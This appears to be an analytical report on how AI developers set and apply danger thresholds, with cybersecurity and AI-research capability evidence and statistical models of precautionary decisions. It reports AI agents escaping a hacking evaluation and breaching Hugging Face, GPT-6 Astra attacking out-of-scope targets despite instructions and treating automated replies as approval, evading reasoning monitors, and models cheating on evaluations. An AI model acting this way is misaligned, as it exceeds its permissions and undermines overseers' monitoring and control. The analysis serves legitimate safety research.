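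Anthropic argued that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace is a reason to expect that pace to continue. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revision makes part of the test easier to check, because a company can look up how fast it progressed in the past but can only guess how fast it would progress now without AI. However, the new test would miss acceleration from AI that is offset by a slowdown elsewhere. In the example, AI accounts for half of all progress, and the pace could jump if the cause of the slowdown, such as a shortage of chips, went away.

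Anthropic therefore made the threshold more precise and raised it. This widened the gap on paper, but it is not evidence that useful AI is any further from dangerous AI, since rewriting a definition does not change what a model can do.

### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5

After Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the code-speeding task no longer provided any reassurance. The model reached a 399× speedup, compared with 190× for Opus 4.6 with standard tools, according to an online summary also titled *Claude Opus 4.6*. Mythos Preview's score was above the level Anthropic had equated with 40 hours of expert work, and METR's reassuring conclusion about Opus 4.6 did not extend to the new model.

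In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the pace of progress had still not doubled, though SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. The Next Web reports that Claude by then wrote a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products, and that the company considered its research significantly faster. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* kept the rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but raised the rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic again found no sustained doubling when it assessed Opus 5.5 in September.

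If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is the most direct evidence of a gap between useful and dangerous AI in any area where developers have set thresholds. A model can be useful enough to write most of a company's code without doubling the pace of AI progress, because people still have to choose the experiments, wait for the results and decide what they mean.

Outsiders have few ways to check that account. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covers events only up to 15 July. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request an outside review of the report but had not, and thezvi thought it should at least do so next time.

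A doubling in the pace of progress is also hard to recognise quickly. Suppose that a capability index normally rises by 15 points a year, that a company finishes a model every two months and that each measurement has a random error of about 2 points. Three models, spread over four months, give an estimate of the pace with a standard error of about 8.5 points a year, too large to tell 15 from 30 reliably. A fourth model reduces the error to about 5.4, which is small enough, but by then progress has run at double speed for six months. OpenAI's framework calls its own measure of faster progress a "lagging indicator". Anthropic can act sooner, because its threshold also covers a doubling it expects but has not yet observed, but it must then rely on its staff's judgement again.

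## From High to Critical in cybersecurity, February to September 2026

OpenAI took 25 days, from 7 August to 1 September 2026, to go from "cannot rule out" to finding that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. By comparison, a company could need half a year to confirm that the pace of AI research has doubled.

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and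 carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

High and Critical are closer together than their names suggest. In a post on cyber resilience from the winter of 2025–26, OpenAI described High as including the ability to develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems. A model that can do this already meets part of the definition of Critical. The remaining differences are how many systems it can break and how much human help it needs, and the framework does not specify how many systems count as "many".

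### GPT-5.3-Codex, February

In November 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, below its High threshold for cybersecurity but predicted that models would cross it "in the near future". It then began planning as though every new model might be High. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, the same reason the company had given for ChatGPT agent in biology.

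OpenAI's reasoning was clearer in cybersecurity than in biology. It examined past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an entire attack, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It used one test for each skill. Excelling on all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, so falling short on any one ruled it out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

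GPT-5.3-Codex improved most clearly on simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so this result measures the model's best performance rather than its reliability. The two models were level on hacking puzzles. On the consistency test, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%.

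That last difference may have been decisive, because OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High because it lacked consistency. The test had three attempts at each of 34 challenges, or 102 in all, so three percentage points is about three attempts, a difference that chance could easily produce.

There was also evidence that the model was below High. The simulated networks did not represent hardened targets, whose defences and monitoring could disrupt an attack. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its long scenarios, which require an attacker to plan over many stages and recover from setbacks. OpenAI had no test that could show a strong model was above High, although it had three good ways of showing that a weak one was below it.

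Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful about the difference. According to Fortune (2026), he posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In September the company was still calling it the first model it had "treated as" High. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published anything that settles whether the model really was High. It has since retired two of the three tests because they are saturated.

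### What OpenAI knew on 7 August, and what it stopped

OpenAI based its August announcement on a few days of preliminary results. The company said that internal tests of Astra had shown significant advances in programming and hacking, and that it had reached its conclusion the night before, based on these results and experts' assessments. It published no scores, so outsiders could not tell whether Astra was slightly or much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time, which it had assessed as High.

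The company had reason to speak before it finished testing because Astra was still in development, and the Critical threshold requires stronger safeguards during development as well as at release. With ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 4, the developer could complete its tests and publish the results with the product.

OpenAI stopped a good deal of work that summer, partly for reasons unrelated to Astra. In July, its agents escaped an internal hacking evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Astra was not involved. The work OpenAI stopped included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

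| Work that OpenAI stopped | Main reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | resumed case by case under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Hugging Face incident | resumed after two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | stricter requirements for safety and security | restarted on 28 August |
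| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | possible Critical capability | many workloads still paused on 18 August |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company's 1 September post tied the two-week pause to the incident. The pause is therefore a poor measure of how much a failure to rule out danger sets a developer back.

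OpenAI restarted the largest run once the new protections were in place, four days before it declared Astra Critical. It had not cleared the model and did not wait to learn how dangerous it was.

One of those protections was automated monitoring, which OpenAI extended on 7 August to all of Astra's work with tools. When a monitor raises a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This applies the rule behind precautionary activation to individual tasks.

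### What changed by 1 September

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the score was weak evidence of its ability because those flaws might have been in its training data. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw recalled from training. OpenAI then assembled a test of 20 serious flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reported that Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

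The strongest evidence came from tests on real products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's experts gave Astra a widely used browser, an operating system and a goal. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not contribute ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, and asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

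This comes very close to a rule-in test, because the model did what the threshold describes. It doesn't fully match the definition, which specifies "many" systems, because the company published two such cases. People also made a small contribution in the browser test by noticing that the protections were missing and setting the second task.

Irregular's results also leave room for doubt. Astra solved far more of the challenges than GPT-5.6 Sol did, including some that involved unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

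| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: flaws in real software and hardware, 226 challenges | 34 | 86 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios, 10 challenges | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI: components like those that isolate its own systems, 22 challenges | 1 | 10 |
| OpenAI: analysing programs without their source code, best of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Someone who read "many" and "hardened" strictly could have stayed with "cannot rule out" on this evidence. OpenAI's reading seems better, because the current official release of a browser is about as hardened as ordinary software gets.

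If the experts had stopped after a day instead of continuing for 29 hours, they would have recorded a failure. So although the tests confirmed Astra's danger in 25 days, ruling it out would have taken longer.

OpenAI began releasing the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the company blocked advanced functions such as creating attacks but allowed defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws. A small group of testers got broader access, with vetted defenders to follow. OpenAI justified the release by citing its safeguards, including monitors that read the model's written reasoning. But OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra controls that reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to.

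### The UK AI Security Institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checks this rise independently, and one of its tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which also notes that the network had no active defences. AISI attributed such gains largely to general progress in programming and autonomy, so models may get better at cyberattacks even if developers don't train them for it.

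Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May both models were succeeding on nearly all of the longest tasks in a separate AISI test suite. AISI needed harder tests, and spent five months building a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network.

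On 1 December AISI announced that two models had solved the hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Eleven successes in a row are informative because a model with a true success rate of 76% would succeed in all 11 runs only about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

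The models received only an objective and worked out new techniques as they went. This is relevant to the second condition for Critical, devising new strategies from a broad goal, about which OpenAI had published less. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and one standard protection was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, so the runs did not test a whole attack from the outside. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

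AISI found in September that Astra, with its hacking safeguards off, completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. Astra still occasionally attacked those targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to exclude them.

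OpenAI had reported the opposite ranking on 1 September. In its tests, which tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Both results can be correct, because the situations differed and a model may behave differently if it recognises a simulation. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to its system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Testers had established Astra's capabilities fairly quickly, but not how it would use them.

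### Why doubt about biology lasts longer

In the same system card, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and below High in AI research, and treated it "precautionarily" as High in biology. OpenAI had first taken the biological precaution almost 14 months earlier, with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It said laboratory studies might still change its conclusion.

Part of the difference is the resources that testing requires. A typical successful run on AISI's hardest network with GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so 11 runs cost roughly $5,000. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues involved 153 people for eight weeks.

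Hacking tests can also use the real target. Experts can let a model attack a copy of a real browser on an isolated computer, then report any flaws it finds to the browser's maker. Biologists have to rely on harmless stand-ins, because nobody can responsibly test a model by having a novice make a biological weapon.

A working attack is also easier to judge than a written answer. On OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge, where the limit was 80%, Astra scored 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes, so whether it passed depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Hacking tests need some interpretation too, since a model can reach the goal by a route the testers left open by mistake. GPT-5.3-Codex did so in two scenarios, and AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. But testers can close the route and rerun the test the same week.

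The Critical threshold in cybersecurity concerns what a model can do alone, so testers need only the model and a target. Testing for the High threshold in biology requires a trial with people, because it concerns what a novice can do with the model's help. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, which would probably take much longer.

Even within cybersecurity, developers can resolve a doubt quickly only if they have the right test. OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra in August by finishing its tests. Its doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex in February arose because no test could confirm High, and OpenAI has apparently never resolved it. Unlike OpenAI with Astra, Google DeepMind settled its hacking alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think without a finding of danger, because the model failed most of the hardest challenges. The Astra case therefore gives little reason to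 expect that the precautions in biology will end soon, or that they will end with a finding of danger.

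## How useful the models were, and what the protections cost

The developers' decisions about safeguards concern only the danger side of the gap between useful and dangerous AI. To assess usefulness, we need to know how much valuable work each model could do when its developer could not show that it was safe. METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete come closest to a common measure, because METR has applied roughly the same method to most of these models.

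### Task lengths

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It doesn't show how long a model can work alone. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), describes it as the amount of human labour a model can replace at that success rate, and warns that many people overstate its precision.

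| Model | Area of doubt | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | biology | 101 min | 58–170 min |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | biology | no METR figure | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | biology | no METR figure | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | biology | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI research | 320 min | 170–729 min |
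| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | cybersecurity | below Opus 4.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI research | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Astra, August 2026 | cybersecurity | about a working week | – |

The 2025 figures come from METR's January update (METR, 2026). The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The entry for Astra is second-hand, because *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to a press report on tests that METR published in November.

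In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the 2025 figures don't. A 20% cut would lower GPT-5's horizon to about 171 minutes, a small change compared with the width of its interval.

The 12-hour figure is much less solid than it looks. An analysis by METR (2026) gives the formula behind it. The chance that a model completes a task is

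p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6 the decline is so gradual that a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success shrinks to little more than one hour at 80%. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cuts the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Stranger still, if Opus 4.6 had made no mistakes at all on tasks under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped to nine hours, because a steeper curve would then have fitted the data.

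When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. This test of usefulness had become saturated, like many of the danger tests.

Among models of the same generation, the length of tasks a model could complete does not predict whether it received biological safeguards. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 121 minutes, slightly longer than that of Opus 4, and OpenAI released it without treating it as High in biology. On an older version of METR's tasks, Opus 4 scored 86 minutes and Sonnet 4 scored 75, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Yet Anthropic gave only Opus 4 the ASL-3 protections. Customers who wanted help with programming could have had nearly as much from Sonnet 4.

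### Usefulness in real research

METR's standard tasks have clear goals and a program can score them. Research often has neither advantage, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work.

The best early evidence of what Astra could do came from mathematics. Mint reports that on 1 August 2026, six days before announcing that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities, OpenAI published Astra's solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Each came with a proof that the program Lean can check step by step, so outsiders did not have to trust the company. OpenAI said the successful runs cost about $2,000 in total, not counting whatever it spent on failures. The results are strong evidence that the model could do work valuable to experts. But mathematicians had already chosen these problems and stated them precisely, which is a large part of research in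 less settled fields.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer tests, which include tasks that depend on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays two of the results. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for Carlsmith's hope that AI can do alignment research, because designing tests is part of that work and nobody can check the quality of a design automatically.

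The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the main figures OpenAI has published on how its own researchers use AI agents.

| Research tasks given to OpenAI's agents | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work | 46%, up from 23% in March 2026 |
| 4–8 hours of human work | 35%, up from 13% |
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
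| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |

These rates are well below what METR's chart implies. By METR's formula, a model with a 40-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 (roughly the value implied for Opus 4.6) should complete about 83% of three-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such differences as proof that the chart badly overstates what AI can do at work.

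He is right that nobody should read METR's horizons as the length of real projects that models can finish. But the two sets of figures measure different things. METR times people who are new to a task, and a task that takes three hours for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code might take a newcomer much longer. The agents' success rate on the shorter tasks also doubled after March, which is substantial progress even if the rate is low. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate.

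In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team, or 30% of its computing power, for three months to keep access to the best agents. Most specialists at the same company credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so agents can be this valuable to researchers without supplying many of the ideas.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which mainly assisted human researchers. Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive.

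METR's trials with software developers gave it good reason to distrust such estimates. But a twelvefold gain in output is compatible with a 1.9-fold gain in pace. If algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research effort, as assumed earlier, a twelvefold gain makes algorithmic progress about 3.5 times as fast. Overall progress is then (1 + 3.5)/2, or about 2.2, times as fast. This is close to 1.9 partly by luck, because staff had used that model for only a small part of the year.

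Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

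These findings weaken the argument, based on Anthropic's August report, that there is a gap between useful and dangerous AI in AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. OpenAI went further, finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it sells, meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It is the first model OpenAI has released that does. That threshold measures how much a model helps OpenAI's own researchers, so greater usefulness was itself the sign of danger.

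### Which came first

The biological precaution came before the strongest evidence that models could contribute to serious research, which appeared in 2026. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person an hour and three quarters. This looks like bad news for anyone hoping to get a lot of safety research out of AI before it becomes dangerous.

That conclusion depends on where we set the usefulness level. If one-hour software tasks are enough, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already reached it, with a horizon of 60 minutes. Anthropic had cleared that model for release under its baseline protections, so in this case usefulness came before the doubt about danger. If the level is half a working day, Opus 4.5 was the first model in METR's January table to reach it, six months after the precaution. If it is a working week, usefulness comes only with the generation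 of Astra.

Whether usefulness or danger came first also depends on what we count as reaching the danger threshold. Anthropic could not rule out dangerous biological capabilities in May 2025, but it did not conclude that a model had them until 2026, when it judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 and that Mythos 5 had done so. By then, according to Anthropic's staff, Opus 4.6 was already doing some week-long research jobs in less than a day with a little help. So models were substantially useful for research before they were dangerous in biology if we date the danger from Anthropic's 2026 conclusion, but not if we date it from May 2025.

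We also can't measure the gap by subtracting one number from the other. In May 2025, Opus 4 had a time horizon of 101 minutes and gave novices a 2.53-fold uplift in planning a biological attack. The first number measures the software work the model can do alone, and the second compares plans written by two groups of people. No known formula converts one into the other, and o3 had a slightly longer time horizon than Opus 4 but received fewer biological safeguards.

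The comparison is easier in cybersecurity because METR's tasks include some of the skills an attacker uses. Astra's mathematical results and the doubt about its hacking ability appeared within a week of each other. Both probably came from the same general gains in reasoning and persistence, which help with mathematics and hacking alike. In AI research, the useful and dangerous levels lie on a single scale, but most of the evidence about where current models fall on it is secret.

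Anthropic released Opus 4 on the day it announced the safeguards, so the timing of the biology concerns did not stop people from using the model for research. For a programmer or a safety researcher, the question is how much those safeguards reduced its usefulness.

### What customers lost

The ASL-3 protections took very little away from most customers. Anthropic sorted possible requests into three groups: those it would prohibit, those that might be legitimate but come close to the dangerous material, and those that are plainly fine. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained its classifiers on them. Anthropic did not design the classifiers to block every isolated fact, even about biological weapons, because its experts believed an attacker would need help with many steps over a long period.

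Classifiers also make mistakes, and Anthropic expected them to refuse some legitimate requests. It predicted that these refusals would affect only a narrow range of traffic and that running the classifiers would require "moderate" extra computing power. The company did not quantify either effect in the report on the safeguards' activation.

Even when the average rate of false refusals is low, a few people may be refused often. Suppose that the classifiers wrongly block one harmless conversation in 1,000, that biologists account for one harmless conversation in 100, and that all the mistakes fall on them. Biologists would then have one in ten of their harmless conversations blocked, and no one else would be affected. Some of those biologists would be working on vaccines and diagnostics, which help defend against the weapons Anthropic is worried about.

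Anthropic's remedy is to exempt organisations it has vetted. An applicant must already have a relationship with the company, show that it is a legitimate organisation with basic security, and have a history of following the rules. Anthropic then turns off particular blocks for the organisation's users, keeps monitoring them, and can turn the blocks back on. This restores most of the model's usefulness to a large laboratory, but does less for a student or a small company in a country where Anthropic has no partners. A malicious insider could also use any exemption to get around the filters.

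Nine months later, Anthropic judged that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". This is the company's own assessment, and it covers its own costs, not its customers'. Still, its staff and customers found the protected models increasingly useful over the same period, so the protections can't have taken away much of what most people wanted.

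Astra's restrictions are a greater burden because they cover a larger part of a legitimate profession. Security staff often need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious or to check that a repair worked, but at launch only a small group of testers could get Astra's help in making one. The restrictions had almost no effect on programmers and mathematicians.

According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had become easier to jailbreak, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Customers may therefore lose some functions because a new model is easier to manipulate than the old one. Anthropic made a similar trade-off with Mythos, its most capable hacking model. Mint reports that the company released a more heavily safeguarded version in June 2026, and that its head of product management called the company "deliberately more conservative" with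 that release.

### The gap with and without protection

Developers usually test for danger with the safeguards off, but customers use the model with them on, so the gap between useful and dangerous is different in testing and in use.

Let U again be the usefulness level and D the danger threshold on a single scale of capability. Suppose that safeguards reduce the help an attacker can get from a model by s points and the help an ordinary customer can get by r points. A protected model must then have a capability of D + s before it helps an attacker as much as an unprotected model at D would. It must have a capability of U + r before customers get the work they wanted. The protected gap is

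(D + s) − (U + r) = (D − U) + (s − r).

With U = 60 and D = 100, the gap without filters is 40. If good filters give s = 20 and r = 2, the gap grows to 40 + 20 − 2 = 58. If filters reduced the model's usefulness to customers as much as to attackers, the gap would stay at 40, however well the filters stopped attacks.

With biological filters, r depends on the user: it is close to zero for a programmer but may be nearly as large as s for a virologist. Almost every user in AI research is in the virologist's position, because a filter that blocked help with AI research would also block the useful work. Filters therefore can't do much there to widen the gap between useful and dangerous AI. Developers have to rely on monitoring and containing the model, which can reduce the danger from its own conduct while researchers continue to use it.

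Unlike U and D, s can change overnight. A universal jailbreak could bring it close to zero until Anthropic repairs the filters, which the company aims to do within days or weeks. If someone stole the weights, s would permanently fall to zero for that copy. For almost a year, Anthropic failed to run its biological filters on contractors' conversations, which also reduced s to zero for the people involved. The protected gap is therefore only as reliable as the protections, whereas a model with too little capability to be dangerous stays harmless even if every safeguard fails.

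More capable models also need stronger safeguards. To keep the help an attacker gets below D, the protection from safeguards, s, must be greater than c − D, where c is the model's capability. If D is 100, a model at 115 needs more than 15 points of protection, and one at 140 needs more than 40. Under Anthropic's plans for its higher safety levels, the safeguards also have to stop more skilled attackers, including those backed by states.

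Anthropic warned in a February 2026 post that some of these protections might prove "outright impossible to implement without collective action". It cited a RAND study on securing model weights. RAND considered its highest level of security, meant to withstand the world's most capable hacking organisations, "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. The new policy Anthropic announced in the same post separates the protections it plans to put in place whatever other companies do from the more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry.

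## What a failure to exclude risk can and cannot show

Developers have mostly applied these safeguards to models they never showed to be dangerous. The table compares the seven main cases. Claude Opus 4.6 is borderline because Anthropic added a written report but no new restrictions.

| Case | Field | Developer's stated reason | State of the tests | Later resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | biology | could not show it was far enough below CBRN-3 | some saturated, none in a laboratory | none for this model |
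| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | biology | small gains might add up | results mostly close to o3's | none for this model |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | biology | readiness for later models | results almost level with o3's | none for this model |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | weapons of mass destruction | reached an alert, could not rule out the critical level | mainly expert judgement | Google found it below the level, after revising the definition |
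| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | cybersecurity | could not rule out High | passed all three rule-out tests, no rule-in test | none for this model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI research | margin unclear | mostly saturated, so staff opinion decided | Anthropic judged it below AI R&D-4, then dropped that threshold |
| Astra, August 2026 | cybersecurity | could not rule out Critical | preliminary, with harder tests still to run | OpenAI found it Critical after 25 days |

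Deep Think and Astra are the only models for which a developer first said that it could not rule out a threshold and later reached a finding, and only one of the two findings was reassuring. In four of the other cases, the developer published no answer and moved on to newer models. This record is too short and too mixed to show that a model has usually reached a threshold when its developer cannot rule it out.

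OpenAI's later wording on biology shows why one shouldn't infer much from a change of status. In September 2026, OpenAI was still treating GPT-6 Astra as High in biology only as a precaution. Two months later, its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) dropped that qualification. According to thezvi, who quotes the card at length, OpenAI "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the High threshold, even though scores on the tests for that threshold had fallen slightly since GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change", but Sequitur Research, another outside tester, found large improvements. The published scores don't explain the change of status. OpenAI may have had other evidence, or it may have decided that the distinction no longer mattered after 16 months of applying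 the safeguards anyway.

### A rule that reproduces the decisions

The companies' policies contain no formula for deciding when to act, but a simple one captures most of what they did. Let c be the testers' best estimate of a model's capability and σ (sigma) the standard deviation of that estimate, a measure of how wrong it is likely to be. D is the danger threshold, and k is the number of standard deviations that the developer wants as a safety margin. The developer acts when

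c + kσ ≥ D.

Suppose the danger threshold D is 100, the usefulness level U is 80 and the developer uses k = 2. A model that measures 85 with σ = 5 gets a total of 95, which is below D, so the developer clears it. The table shows four ways this result can change.

| What changes | c | σ | k | D | c + kσ | Decision | Gap, D − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 5 | 2 | 100 | 95 | clear | 20 |
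| The tests get worse | 85 | 10 | 2 | 100 | 105 | act | 20 |
| The model gets stronger | 92 | 5 | 2 | 100 | 102 | act | 20 |
| The developer gets more cautious | 85 | 5 | 3 | 100 | 100 | act | 20 |
| Serious harm gets easier | 85 | 5 | 2 | 94 | 95 | act | 14 |

The developer would make the same announcement in all four cases where it acts. The gap between useful and dangerous AI narrows only in the last case, where attackers have learned to do serious harm with a less capable model.

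The rule does not include U, so a developer can apply it without knowing whether anyone finds the model useful. An activation by itself is therefore not evidence about U, and inferring the distance from U to D requires evidence about both.

An activation does limit how large the estimated margin can be. Rearranging the rule gives

D − c ≤ kσ.

With σ = 5 and k = 2, the testers' best estimate for a model that triggers the safeguards is at most 10 points below the threshold. With σ = 10, it could be 20 points below. A failure to rule out danger therefore shows that a model is close to the threshold only if the tests are precise, and developers seldom publish enough information to calculate σ.

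Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4 is one of the few cases where outsiders can try applying a fixed statistical rule that requires action if the 95% interval for uplift extends past the limit for acceptable risk. If the trial's ± figures are standard deviations, the interval ran up to about 3.6×, past the 2.8× limit, which would trigger action. With the same average scores and the same variation between people, groups of about 120 instead of nine would have lowered the upper end to 2.8×, and the model would have passed. Anthropic's own standard was stricter, but under a fixed statistical rule, whether a company announces that it cannot rule out danger can depend on how many contractors it hires.

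### How uncertainty uses up the gap

A developer following the rule can clear a model only if c is below D − kσ. The model is useful only if c is at least U. Models that are both useful and clearable therefore lie between U and D − kσ, and the width of that range is the certifiable gap:

(D − kσ) − U = (D − U) − kσ.

With D = 100, U = 80 and k = 2, the certifiable gap is 10 points when σ = 5, so the developer can clear useful models between 80 and 90. When σ = 10, the certifiable gap is zero, and every model good enough to be useful triggers the safeguards, even though the real gap is still 20 points. When σ = 12, the developer can't clear even a model at 77, which is too weak to be useful.

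The announcements would be the same if the tests had stayed at σ = 5 and D had fallen to 90, since (90 − 80) − 10 is also zero. Someone who followed only the announcements might therefore conclude that useful AI had become dangerous. In both situations, customers can no longer get a useful model that its developer has shown to be below the threshold. Better tests would restore the certifiable gap in the first situation, but if D had fallen, the developer would need better safeguards.

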